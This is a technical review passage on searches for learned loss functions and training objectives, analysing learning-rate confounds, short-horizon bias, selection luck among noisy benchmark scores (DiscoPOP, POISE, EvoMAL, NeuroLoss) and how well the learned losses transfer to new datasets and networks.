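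They then fitted learning rate schedules for a small network on MNIST, using runs of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. When they trained for 20,000 steps with each schedule, the one fitted to 100 steps gave a training loss more than a thousand times that of the one fitted to 20,000. Error rates differed less, but the schedule fitted to 1,000 steps still gave noticeably worse test error than those fitted to longer runs.

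These experiments concern learning rates and momentum. A fixed loss function has less freedom than a schedule, but it can still change the step size during training. The slope of a classification loss depends on the probability the model gives to the right class, which tends to rise as training proceeds. A loss that is steep at low probabilities and nearly flat above 0.8 would therefore produce large steps early and small ones later, much like a decaying learning rate. The flat part could look like an advantage in a short run because it damps noise, but it could stall the model in a longer one.

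### The learning rate inside a loss

A loss can also change the learning rate in a much simpler way. If a search multiplies a loss L by a constant c, plain gradient descent takes the step

θ_new = θ − α∇(cL) = θ − (cα)∇L

Multiplying the loss by a constant c has the same effect on gradient descent, with or without momentum, as changing the learning rate from α to cα. The equivalence fails with weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero at every step, because multiplying the loss by c does not multiply the decay. So if the fixed learning rate is five times too low for cross-entropy, a search can improve on cross-entropy by returning five times cross-entropy.

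Adam, a widely used optimiser, mostly removes this effect. It keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient, and after a correction for the first few steps it moves the parameters by

−α · m / (√v + ε)

Multiplying the loss by c multiplies both m and √v by c, and because Adam divides m by √v, its step stays almost the same. The constant ε, which prevents division by zero, doesn't scale with the loss, but it is so small that it matters only when gradients are also tiny. For a first gradient of 0.02 and a learning rate α = 0.01, gradient descent moves the parameter by 0.0002 if c = 1 and 0.002 if c = 10, while Adam moves it by 0.01 in both cases.

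An objective whose advantage came from a better learning rate would therefore lose it under Adam. Under gradient descent, the advantage would also disappear once someone tuned the learning rate for the standard loss, and if the rate were already high, the objective's extra factor could make training diverge. An objective that acts as a hidden learning-rate schedule would also lose most of its advantage under Adam, because Adam's running averages follow slow changes in gradient size and cancel most of their effect.

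One candidate from Lu and colleagues' preference search, the Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss, multiplies DPO's loss by 0.9, and by a further 0.5 on pairs where ρ is negative. All training runs in that search used AdamW, whose updates barely change when the whole loss is multiplied by a constant, so the 0.9 had almost no effect. Any real difference from DPO has to come from halving the weight of pairs the model has moved the wrong way.

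Raymond's thesis tests how much of a learned loss's advantage comes from the learning rate. He compared cross-entropy with EvoMAL, his search method for symbolic losses, by training the network AllCNN-C on CIFAR-10 at a range of learning rates, with five runs of each method per rate. At low rates EvoMAL had a large lead, but he calls this lead artificial because the learned loss was compensating for the poorly chosen rate. It also compensated at high rates, though some runs failed to converge. Near the best rate EvoMAL still outperformed cross-entropy, but by a smaller margin.

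So on this task, the learning rate accounts for part of the advantage but not all of it. The experiment covers one dataset and one network. It also appears to repeat the search at every learning rate. If so, it doesn't show how a loss found at one rate behaves at another, which someone reusing a finished loss needs to know.

Raymond traces part of the remaining advantage to regularisation. Two of EvoMAL's losses share the general form

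φ₀ · |log(φ₁p)|

where p is the probability of the right class. The factor φ₀ is a pure scale, so under gradient descent it acts as a learning rate. With φ₁ = 1 the rest is ordinary cross-entropy. With φ₁ = 1.1 the loss reaches zero at p = 1/1.1 = 0.909 and rises again beyond it, so training pushes the model back when it becomes more confident than that. Label smoothing does nearly the same. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for the right class is 0.91.

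Raymond shows that the two losses push in the same directions at the very start of training and when the training error is close to zero, but differ in between. The learned loss also has a sharp corner at its minimum, where its slope with respect to p jumps from −1.1 to +1.1, and he warns that this can make training unstable.

Below the corner, the slope is −1/p regardless of φ₁. A training run too short for any image to reach a probability of 0.909 would produce the same model with φ₁ = 1 as with φ₁ = 1.1, so the search could not distinguish the two values. Protection against overconfidence is mostly useful late in training, after a short inner loop has ended.

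A fair baseline for a learned loss is cross-entropy with a tuned learning rate, schedule and amount of label smoothing. The learned loss may have a different natural scale, so it needs its own tuning, with the same number of trial runs. A comparison at one shared learning rate can favour either loss.

### Losses found in five epochs

The three best losses from the CIFAR-10 search by Lu and colleagues kept their lead over cross-entropy in 100-epoch runs and on other networks, which is evidence that short runs can be good enough. If short-horizon bias had dominated the search, at least some of that lead should have disappeared. The search was also robust to changes in GPT-4's sampling temperature and in how Lu and colleagues presented earlier results to it, across three independent runs of each variant.

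This is limited evidence because GPT-4 built on label smoothing and squared error, which people had used in full-length training for years. Its proposals drew on knowledge from long runs that was not in the five-epoch scores. An evolutionary search that starts from random formulas does not draw on that knowledge.

The study also trained only the winning losses for 100 epochs. Short-horizon bias leads a search to discard candidates that start slowly, so a loss that ranked tenth after five epochs might have come first after 100. Testing this would require training a sample of the rejected losses for 100 epochs and comparing the rankings at five and 100 epochs. A stricter test would also tune cross-entropy's learning rate and label smoothing at 100 epochs.

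The preference search that produced DiscoPOP trained each candidate for the full two epochs, which took about 30 minutes on eight processors. But every run used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the other settings of an existing DPO recipe, along with the single value of β whose effects the previous section described. The search therefore compared its candidates under settings that people had chosen with DPO in mind.

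### Objectives that take progress as an input

One response to the problem is to give the objective an input that tracks how far training has progressed. Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) did this for two learned objectives in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO) keeps PPO's probability ratio r and advantage A and replaces the clip with a small neural network. Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) replaces more, using a recurrent network that processes a stretch of the agent's experience backwards and outputs the targets for updating both the policy and the agent's predictions.

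Jackson and colleagues gave LPO an extra input, n/N, where n is the number of interactions with the environment so far and N is the total number that training will include. LPG received both n/N and log N because its search included runs of different lengths. With log N, it could learn to treat the midpoint of a short run differently from the midpoint of a long one.

The search for the new LPG used small grid mazes, and the tests used held-out mazes over a range of training lengths. The new LPG finished with a higher return than the original at every length, and on one task with sparse rewards it reached the maximum in an eighth of the steps. At the same step, its long runs usually had a lower return than its short runs, but they overtook them later. Short-horizon bias prevents this trade of early return for later return. The policy also stayed random for longer when N was larger, which left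 more time to explore.

When Jackson and colleagues added a hand-written learning rate schedule to the original LPG, its results hardly changed.

The search for a new version of LPO used one game, a simplified Space Invaders, and one training length of 10 million steps. The resulting objective was then tested on other small games and on simulated robots, where training lasted 50 million steps. The paper reports that it beat both the original LPO and PPO on a wide range of tasks, with three seeds each. Early in training, the new objective does not limit how much more likely good actions can become, and on average it keeps the policy random. By the end, both tendencies have reversed. PPO users can also reduce the clip range and the reward for randomness by hand over a run. Comparing the new objective with a well-tuned PPO schedule of this kind would show how much of the gain requires a learned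 objective.

The extra inputs worked only when Jackson and colleagues trained the new LPG with evolution strategies that scored each candidate at the end of a whole training run. When they instead trained it by differentiating through a short window of updates, as the original LPG's designers had done, it scored lower at every training length and showed no consistent adaptation to N.

The main drawback of full-length training runs during the search is that they use the compute that short runs were meant to save. Simulated grids and small games need little enough compute to make full runs practical, but training a large model from start to finish thousands of times is impractical.

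The user must also fix the training length N in advance. Stopping the LPO version halfway leaves a policy that is still exploring, and continuing past N gives the network values of n/N above 1, which it never received during the search. Jackson and colleagues add that strong robustness guarantees are hard to obtain for LPG.

### Losses that change during training

Raymond and colleagues' method, Adaptive Loss Function Learning (AdaLFL), drops the separate search and changes the loss while the model trains. It starts from a small loss network prepared with 2,500 updates of Bechtle and colleagues' method. After each training step, AdaLFL updates the loss network once more in the same way, using cross-entropy on a batch of validation images as the task loss. The model then continues training from its current weights instead of starting again.

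They compared AdaLFL with cross-entropy, with a loss learned beforehand and then fixed, and with a version that adapts only the learning rate in the same step-by-step way. These are some of the test error rates, in per cent, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | Cross-entropy | Loss learned beforehand | Adaptive learning rate | AdaLFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.71 | 8.83 | 8.66 | 7.88 |
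| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 10.36 | 10.24 | 9.66 | 9.03 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN-C | 10.30 | 10.15 | 6.72 | 8.35 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN 28-10 | 30.46 | 31.08 | 22.88 | 26.68 |
| SVHN (house numbers), WRN 16-8 | 5.12 | 5.00 | 3.67 | 4.41 |

AdaLFL beat cross-entropy and the fixed learned loss on all twelve tasks in the study. But on the last three tasks in the table, adapting only the learning rate did better than adapting the loss function. Raymond and colleagues call this lead slight, though it is almost four points on CIFAR-100. They suspect that the fixed learning rates they took from earlier work were poor for these tasks. None of the runs used a hand-written learning rate schedule, so cross-entropy is a weak baseline on these three. The ResNet-18 result is better evidence that the learned loss itself helps, because adapting the learning rate gained almost nothing there, while AdaLFL still reduced errors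 by about a tenth.

The search for the loss learned beforehand used an inner loop of one step. Raymond and colleagues tried longer inner loops on AllCNN-C, up to the 20 steps that fitted in memory, and the error fell only from 10.15% to 9.74%. They conclude that extending the inner loop does not remove short-horizon bias. But 20 steps is a tiny part of a 100,000-step run, so the result is weak evidence about inner loops of several thousand steps. The adaptive learning rate reached an error of 6.72% on the same task, which suggests that much of AdaLFL's lead there came from changing the step size over time.

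AdaLFL optimises only one step ahead. It fits the loss function to the current stage of training instead of the first, but it still favours whatever lowers the validation loss soonest. When Wu and colleagues adapted learning rates in a similar way, optimising five steps ahead, the rates quickly shrank until training almost stopped. AdaLFL's loss functions often flatten once the model has converged. Raymond and colleagues describe this as built-in early stopping with a regularising effect, but caution that it can end training too soon.

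AdaLFL may avoid the worst of short-horizon bias because it makes only one small adjustment per step, whereas Wu and colleagues deliberately optimised their short-term score as fully as they could. They warned against relying on weak optimisation to limit the bias, since a better optimiser would then produce worse models.

Training ResNet-18 took 8.38 hours with AdaLFL and 1.81 hours with cross-entropy, and on CIFAR-100 the times were 50.49 and 8.81 hours. In the time AdaLFL takes, one could complete four or five cross-entropy runs at different learning rates. Raymond and colleagues suggest adjusting the loss only every 100 to 1,000 steps to save time.

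An adaptive loss also doesn't give users a finished formula to use in place of cross-entropy in other settings. Each new model needs its own validation data and its own hand-written loss to steer the adaptation, and it trains more slowly.

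## Picking a winner from noisy scores

A model trained twice under the same objective rarely gets the same score, because the order of the training data and the model's sampled answers change between runs. In a language model search, the judge's grades can change too. Most searches score each candidate once and keep the highest scorer. That candidate is probably better than average, but it was probably also lucky, so its score tends to overstate its quality.

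### The best of N

The effect is easiest to calculate when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose N objectives have the same true quality μ, and each measured score is μ plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The highest score is below μ + xσ only if all N scores are, which has probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x.

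Because Φ(2) is 0.977, a single score lands more than two standard deviations above μ only 2.3% of the time. With 64 candidates, the probability that all stay below that level is 0.977⁶⁴, or about 0.23, so the best score exceeds it 77% of the time.

Differentiating Φ(x)^N gives the probability density of the maximum, and its average is

E_N = ∫ x · N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the standard normal density. The integral has no simple closed form for large N, but a computer evaluates it easily:

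| Number of candidates N | Expected best score, in σ above μ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 64 | 2.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The winner of a search over 64 equally good objectives will score, on average, 2.34σ above μ. A new model trained with that objective has an expected score of μ, because the noise in the new run is independent of the noise in the search.

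Real candidates differ in quality. If their true qualities are also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, then on average a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the mean is real. With τ = σ = 1 and 64 candidates, the expected lead is 3.31 and half of it is real, so picking the top score is much better than picking at random. With σ three times τ, only a tenth of the lead is real. As a search improves, it can move towards this second case, because its remaining candidates are all close to a good baseline and so differ little in quality.

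### The noise in MT-Bench

Lu and colleagues scored their roughly 100 preference objectives on MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, each with a follow-up. The top candidate, the Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile Loss (DBAQL), scored 7.978, and DPO scored 7.888. Over 160 answers, DBAQL's lead totals about 14 grade points.

Lu and colleagues did not repeat runs to measure σ, but four of their scores come from models trained with DPO or something very close to it. They trained one of these models themselves, using DPO. Another, which Hugging Face had published, was trained with the same recipe and scored 7.810. The scores of these two models differ by as much as those of the best and worst of the seven losses Lu and colleagues catalogued.

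The other two scores come from a log of GPT-4's proposals. One candidate, which scored 7.709, subtracted a margin of 0.1 from ρ before multiplying by β. At β = 0.05, this shifts the input to DPO's loss by 0.005 and changes the slope at the start of training by 0.25%. The other, which scored 7.872, was meant to give more weight to recent samples, but its code weighted pairs by their position in the batch. With two pairs per processor, the weights were 0.9 and 1, so this was also almost DPO.

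The four scores have a mean of 7.82 and a standard deviation of 0.08. If all 100 candidates had been as good as DPO, the expected best score would have been 7.82 + 2.51 × 0.08, or about 8.02, higher than DBAQL's score. That assumption is too generous, since only one of the first 14 candidates scored in the log beat DPO's 7.888, and one scored as low as 6.4. But even 20 candidates as good as DPO would give an expected best of 7.97. The search's top score is therefore about what luck alone could have produced. The standard deviation is a rough estimate because it comes from only four runs, and part of the gap to Hugging Face's model may come from differences in setup.

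DBAQL may be close to DPO for most of a run. It mixes a logistic and an exponential loss, and the weight on the logistic loss is σ(v), where σ is the function used in DiscoPOP's formula and v is the variance of ρ in the batch. In a batch of two pairs, this weight exceeds 0.99 once their values of ρ differ by a little over 3. From then on, DBAQL is practically DPO with β = 0.05/0.9 ≈ 0.056.

Noise also influences what the search tries next. The position-weighted loss scored 7.872, which was below DPO's score, but GPT-4 described the result as a slight increase and treated it as encouraging. It then proposed the Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss (PADLL), which was one of the best losses in later tests. The mistaken inference preceded a good candidate in this case, but a search that treats differences of this size as meaningful will also pursue many ideas that don't improve the loss.

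### The seven losses on later tests

Lu and colleagues then tested the seven catalogued losses on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on summarisation. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares the trained model's answers to roughly 800 instructions with those of a reference model. The benchmark reports a win rate and a second version of it that corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. For summarisation, they trained new models on about 8,000 preference pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. GPT-4 then compared these models' summaries of 694 other posts with summaries written by people.

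| Loss | Form | MT-Bench (used in the search) | AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4, % | TL;DR win rate against human summaries, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | logistic and exponential, mixed by the variance of ρ | 7.978 | 10.7 | 84.7 |
| AQL | logistic and hinge, mixed by ρ | 7.953 | 11.1 | 81.9 |
| PADLL | DPO with half weight where ρ is negative | 7.941 | 14.1 | 88.5 |
| AQFL | logistic and hinge, mixed by the distance of ρ from a batch statistic | 7.931 | 13.6 | 85.0 |
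| CELL | logistic and exponential in equal parts | 7.925 | 10.3 | 86.3 |
| DiscoPOP | logistic and exponential, mixed by ρ | 7.916 | 13.2 | 87.6 |
| Policy Focused Loss | logistic or hinge, depending on which answer the model finds likelier | 7.900 | 8.2 | 79.8 |
| DPO, for comparison | logistic | 7.888 | 11.2 | 88.3 |

The standard errors are about one point for both win rates. All seven losses beat DPO in the search, but only three did on AlpacaEval, and only one did on summarisation, by 0.3 points. DBAQL fell below DPO on both. Against GPT-4 the shortfall was well within the standard error, but against the model before preference training, DBAQL won 72.1% of comparisons and DPO 78.7%.

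Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the order on one test matches the order on another. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 when there is no relation. For n losses whose ranks on the two tests differ by d, it is

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For n = 7 the denominator is 336.

| Tests compared | Σd² | Rank correlation, seven losses | Without the Policy Focused Loss |
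|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench and AlpacaEval | 38 | 0.32 | −0.09 |
| MT-Bench and TL;DR | 56 | 0 | −0.60 |
| AlpacaEval and TL;DR | 18 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

The search score predicted the order on the later tests poorly, while the later tests agreed with each other fairly well. This pattern would make sense if the losses did differ in quality but their order in the search was largely luck. But seven losses are too few to establish that. With seven, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the Policy Focused Loss raises every correlation because it came last on all three tests.

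MT-Bench could still separate good losses from very bad ones, despite the low correlations. These seven losses are the top of a list of about 100, so their scores lie within 0.078 of each other and would be hard for any test to rank. However, KTO's results are some evidence against MT-Bench even at wider gaps. KTO, a hand-written preference objective, scored 7.603 on MT-Bench, far below all seven, but its 12.6% on AlpacaEval was higher than the scores of DPO and four of the discovered losses.

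The standard errors for AlpacaEval cover the uncertainty from using a limited set of instructions, but not the variation between training runs, which can be larger. After correction for length, Lu and colleagues' DPO model won 63.3% of comparisons with the model it started from, while Hugging Face's DPO model won 59.9%. The difference is almost seven standard errors, although both models were trained with the same objective. DiscoPOP scored 65.2% on this measure, only 1.8 points above the better DPO model. Lu and colleagues single out this measure as the one on which DiscoPOP's lead over the other top losses is significant.

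### How DiscoPOP became the winner

DiscoPOP came sixth of the seven losses in the search. Lu and colleagues chose it and gave it that name after the later tests, in which they found that it and PADLL performed consistently well. They also cite its unusual shape as a reason for the choice. The later tests were therefore a second round of selection. They were a fair check of the seven losses as a group, because the tests had not influenced the search, but the results for whichever loss the researchers picked are subject to selection luck.

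The bias from this second round is probably modest, because Lu and colleagues did not simply choose the loss with the highest score. DiscoPOP came third on AlpacaEval's win rate against GPT-4 and second on summarisation, behind PADLL both times. If seven losses are equally good, the highest score is expected to be 1.35σ above the mean, but the third highest only 0.35σ above it.

The highlighted gain is small even without a correction for selection. DiscoPOP's win rate against GPT-4 is 13.2%, two points above DPO's 11.2%, or 1.4 standard errors if the two win rates are treated as independent. On summarisation, DiscoPOP was slightly below DPO. The tables support the claim that DiscoPOP is competitive with DPO at β = 0.05, but estimating its advantage requires new training runs and a test that was not used to select DiscoPOP.

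### POISE and thirty competition problems

Xia and colleagues searched for reinforcement learning objectives with a system called POISE. It started from GRPO, which samples several answers to the same problem, eight in this study, and sets the advantage of each to

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the answer's reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Agents built on Gemini 3 Pro wrote variants of this rule, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 5,000 mathematics problems under each, and used the results and their own written analyses to choose what to modify next. The search covered 64 algorithms including GRPO itself.

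The best variant raised the overall score, a weighted average over six mathematics benchmarks, from 47.8 to 52.5. The biggest change was on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, where the result rose from 26.7% (8 problems) to 43.3% (13 problems).

| Benchmark | Weight | GRPO, % | Best variant, % | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 0.20 | 26.7 | 43.3 | +3.3 |
| AIME24 | 0.20 | 50.0 | 53.3 | +0.7 |
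| AMC | 0.15 | 84.3 | 88.0 | +0.5 |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.4 | 73.6 | +0.2 |
| Minerva | 0.15 | 24.6 | 24.3 | −0.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.15 | 35.4 | 35.3 | 0.0 |

Five AIME25 problems account for more than two thirds of the gain. On the three larger benchmarks, at the bottom of the table, the variant and GRPO are nearly equal. Those benchmarks score one answer per problem, but the AIME and AMC results count a problem as solved if any of 32 sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, so problems it rarely solves can count as solved in one evaluation and not in the next.

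Xia and colleagues' evolutionary selector used the same weighted average that they report as the result, so all six benchmarks were meta-training tasks. They describe the benchmarks as held-out, which is true only of the model's training. They report no repeated runs of GRPO or of the winner, and no results for the winner on other models.

How much of the gain could be luck depends on σ, the standard deviation of the overall score between runs of the same algorithm. If all 64 algorithms were equally good, σ would have to be about 2.0 points, or three AIME problems, for luck to produce an expected lead of 4.6 points. If σ were 1 point, the expected lead would be 2.3 points. Training GRPO five or ten times with different seeds would show which value of σ is more accurate.

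The lead could also be real but come from something other than the proposed mechanism. Xia and colleagues attribute much of the progress to "analytic-variance scaling", which appeared in the winner's parent, AV-GRPO, with an overall score of 50.9. It replaces s by

√( mean of r² − (mean of r)² )

This is the ordinary standard deviation formula, so it equals s. If one of eight answers earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, both versions give s = 0.33 and an advantage of 2.65 for the correct answer. As printed, AV-GRPO's scaling differs from GRPO's only in how it treats values of s near zero. AV-GRPO also had a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a smaller bonus for randomness. Xia and colleagues caution that its gain reflects the whole set of changes. The winner then computed m and s from correctly formatted answers only, gave all other answers a fixed penalty, and adjusted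 for length.

POISE does not always expand the highest-scoring algorithms. Xia and colleagues defend this by comparing the best descendants of parents chosen in the same round. In 26 of 50 pairs, the lower-scoring parent had the higher-scoring best descendant. They take this as support for keeping weaker parents, but it is also close to chance, which suggests that differences in score between the selected parents carried little information. Most parents eventually had a descendant that outscored them, but the best descendant's score is a maximum of several noisy scores, so noise may account for some of the improvement.

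The training curves are part of the evidence that the improvement is real. Xia and colleagues report that the stronger variants had steadier reward and entropy (a measure of how random the policy is) during training. They argue that this points to systematic differences, not just fluctuations in the final scores. Every variant also had the same training budget and evaluation procedure. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of full training runs limited controlled follow-up trials, that transfer beyond mathematics is not yet established, and that their explanations of the gains are hypotheses.

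A second, smaller search gives firmer evidence, but about answer length. Xia and colleagues asked for algorithms that shorten the model's answers without losing accuracy, and the best of ten variants cut the mean length from 474 to 336 words. Sampling noise could hardly produce this 29% drop, because the mean is taken over a large number of answers. The same variant's overall score of 51.7 is open to the same doubts as the main result, and both searches compare their winners with the same GRPO result.

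### Selection on past data in finance

Finance researchers have studied this problem for longer than machine learning researchers have, because investors can test any number of trading strategies on the same price history, a method called backtesting. The same problem arises for learned objectives in *AlphaLoss*, where a language model proposes objectives for choosing a portfolio, scores them by backtest and refines the ones that do well. The resulting objectives combine many terms, including average returns, several measures of loss, volatility and diversification. The reported portfolios outperform classical strategies.

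Unlike a training run, a backtest gives the same score every time the same strategy is run on the same history, so researchers cannot average out the luck by repeating it. Only data from another period can expose luck that comes from the history itself. Each term added to an objective also gives the search another way to fit events that will not recur.

The usual score for a strategy is the Sharpe ratio, its mean return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. To correct for selection, analysts use the deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares the winner with the best score that luck would be expected to produce. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, gives this threshold as the standard deviation of all the trials' Sharpe ratios multiplied by

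(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The formula approximates E_N. For N = 64 it gives 2.37, compared with the exact 2.34.

Calculating the threshold requires a record of every trial, including the failures, and the result depends on which candidates were tried. The spread of scores includes real differences in quality, so a few very bad candidates, such as a GRPO variant in Xia and colleagues' search that scored 14.1 overall, would raise the threshold for the other candidates. Gençay shows that adding candidates can also lower the threshold. Once a search has tried more than a few, adding another with an average score shrinks the measured spread by more than it raises the factor for N, so the threshold falls. A search that has access to its own threshold could lower it by adding mediocre near-copies of earlier candidates.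 Gençay's remedies are a minimum value for the spread and a threshold that can never fall.

N is also misleading when some candidates are near-copies. In Gençay's searches, 100 strategies behaved like only 6 to 8 independent ones, because similar strategies gain and lose on the same days. With 7 independent candidates, the expected best is 1.35σ above the mean, compared with 2.51σ for 100. Overlap lowers the expected best less in searches for training objectives. Two nearly identical losses share the noise from the benchmark's questions, but each has its own training run, which adds separate noise, as the scores of the near-copies of DPO show.

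Another measure, the probability of backtest overfitting, does not depend on the shape of the noise. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) defines it as the probability that the strategy with the best past score ranks below the median on other data. Analysts estimate it by splitting the history in many ways, each time picking the best strategy on one half and checking its rank on the other. DBAQL would count as overfitted by this criterion because it ranked first of seven in the search but fifth on both AlpacaEval and summarisation. Researchers could apply the same procedure to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, although it would not detect luck in the training runs.

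Gençay applied the threshold in searches where language models proposed trading strategies, with 100 candidates per search. All 16 searches without the threshold produced a winning strategy, while 36 of the 37 searches with it produced none. On later data, no group of searches earned returns clearly different from zero, so the winners found without the threshold were probably the result of picking the best of many noisy scores.

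A winner picked from many candidates can still keep most of its gain on held-out data. In *MadEvolve* (2026), a language model evolved trading code through 990 candidates. The winner's profit rose from $83,000 to $533,000 on the data used for selection and from $47,000 to $271,000 on a held-out test set. Much of the gain came from trading 6.6 times as much, however, and the Sharpe ratio on the test set rose proportionally less, from 3.82 to 4.45.

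## Learned classification losses on new datasets and networks

Researchers most often test whether a learned classification loss keeps its advantage on new data by finding the loss on CIFAR-10 and using it unchanged on CIFAR-100. Both datasets have 50,000 small training photographs, but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of 10, so each class has 500 images instead of 5,000.

### From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100

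*Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used this check to compare EvoMAL, which evolves formulas, with three other search methods. These were ML3, Bechtle and colleagues' method of training a loss network; TaylorGLO, which searches among polynomials; and GP-LFL, which is EvoMAL without the gradient-based tuning of coefficients and stands in for earlier genetic programming methods.

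They ran each search five times on CIFAR-10 for each of seven image networks. For each method and network, they took the best of the five losses and used it to train the same network on CIFAR-100. The dataset therefore changed and the network did not. These are the error rates on CIFAR-100, in per cent, averaged over five training runs:

| Network | Cross-entropy | ML3 | TaylorGLO | GP-LFL | EvoMAL |
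|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 52.6 | 77.4 | 55.4 | 53.3 | 53.2 |
| VGG-16 | 30.3 | 31.7 | 31.6 | 31.7 | 31.2 |
| AllCNN-C | 28.3 | 28.2 | 41.9 | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 24.7 | 60.0 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 23.3 |
| PreResNet | 29.1 | 28.4 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 29.0 |
| WideResNet | 22.9 | 24.5 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 22.4 |
| SqueezeNet | 31.8 | 34.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | 31.7 |

On CIFAR-100, EvoMAL did better than cross-entropy on five of the seven networks, GP-LFL on three, and ML3 and TaylorGLO on two each. On CIFAR-10, EvoMAL had done better on all seven. It made 9% fewer errors than cross-entropy on average there, but less than 1% fewer on CIFAR-100. Its advantage probably shrank by more than this, because the CIFAR-10 figures average over all five losses and the CIFAR-100 figures use only the best one.

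Judging by the spread between runs, only three of EvoMAL's seven differences on CIFAR-100 are distinguishable from noise. It did better on ResNet-18 and WideResNet and worse on VGG-16. The other four differences are smaller than two standard errors.

The other methods sometimes failed badly. With ResNet-18, ML3 had cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 6.6% to 5.8%, but its loss more than doubled the error on CIFAR-100. With AllCNN-C, TaylorGLO had a slightly lower error than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, but its error on CIFAR-100 was almost 50% higher.

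On AlexNet and VGG-16, every learned loss did worse than cross-entropy after transfer, although all of them had beaten it on CIFAR-10. Raymond and colleagues conclude that the losses had probably meta-overfitted to CIFAR-10. The gap is larger than noise could explain for all four methods on VGG-16, but only for ML3 and TaylorGLO on AlexNet.

Two other results from the study complicate this conclusion. All four methods again produced losses worse than cross-entropy when they searched directly on CIFAR-100 with the PyramidNet network. The best had an error of 26.6%, compared with 25.3% for cross-entropy, so a loss can fail on CIFAR-100 even when it was found there. With WideResNet, the EvoMAL loss from CIFAR-10 gave a lower error on CIFAR-100 (22.4%) than the losses EvoMAL found on CIFAR-100 (22.8%), though the transferred loss had the advantage of being the best of five.

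Going from ten classes to 100 also changes the probabilities that the loss receives, so a loss could fail on CIFAR-100 without having overfitted to the CIFAR-10 images. Training networks with the same losses on ten-class subsets of CIFAR-100 would separate the two explanations. If the advantage returned, the number of classes would be the more likely cause of the failure.

The gains were also smaller than in earlier work even on the datasets and networks where the losses were learned. Previous papers had reported accuracy gains of up to 5%, which Raymond and colleagues could not reproduce when they tuned the learning rate and training length of the cross-entropy baseline.

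### NeuroLoss and the move to large networks

A learned loss can lose its advantage when the network changes, even if the dataset stays the same. In *Neural Loss Function Evolution for Large-Scale Image Classifier Convolutional Neural Networks*, Morgan and Hougen (2024) first ran a low-compute search on CIFAR-10, using a network with only 14,000 parameters. The winning loss, which they call the Bessel Loss, reached 58.8% accuracy on that network over 30 runs, compared with 58.5% for cross-entropy. They then used it to train EfficientNetV2-Small, which has 20 million parameters, with heavy augmentation (random changes to the training images). That network reached 94.5% accuracy with the Bessel Loss and 95.8% with cross-entropy, so it made about a third more errors with the Bessel Loss.

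They next looked for a short training run that would rank losses in the same order as full training of the large network. They measured agreement by Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of losses that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For the small network the correlation was 0.18, so the two tests ranked 59% of pairs in the same order.

They tried three networks at six image sizes, and the correlations showed no pattern. The highest, 0.51, means agreement on about 75% of pairs and came from training EfficientNetV2-Small itself on reduced images for 8,000 steps. Some of its lead is probably luck, because it is the highest of 18 correlations, each estimated from 30 losses. They used this setup for the main search, which ran for 100 hours on one processor.

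Because even the best short run was an imperfect guide, they followed the search with an elimination protocol. Each round trained the remaining losses from scratch for longer, on larger images and with stronger augmentation:

| Round | Losses trained | Steps per loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 25 | 48,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 64,000 |

That adds up to 5.8 million training steps, compared with about 4.6 million for the completed runs in the search. Morgan and Hougen then tested the three remaining losses, NeuroLoss1 to NeuroLoss3, on other networks and datasets, including photographs of cars (196 classes), flowers (102 classes) and everyday objects (Caltech101, 102 classes). The table gives test accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs. EffNet is EfficientNetV2-Small, and fine-tuning means starting from weights already trained on ImageNet.

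| Test | Cross-entropy | With label smoothing | NeuroLoss1 | NeuroLoss2 | NeuroLoss3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, EffNet | 95.83 | – | 95.95 | 95.91 | 95.82 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 95.67 | – | 95.86 | 95.84 | 95.76 |
| CIFAR-10, SEResNeXt | 95.22 | – | 95.83 | 95.60 | 95.79 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 79.64 | – | 79.85 | 79.63 | 80.04 |
| Cars, EffNet from scratch | 82.73 | 84.67 | 85.46 | 85.70 | 86.44 |
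| Flowers, EffNet from scratch | 88.15 | 87.82 | 88.58 | 87.38 | 88.41 |
| Caltech101, EffNet from scratch | 84.12 | 84.50 | 85.15 | 84.23 | 84.82 |
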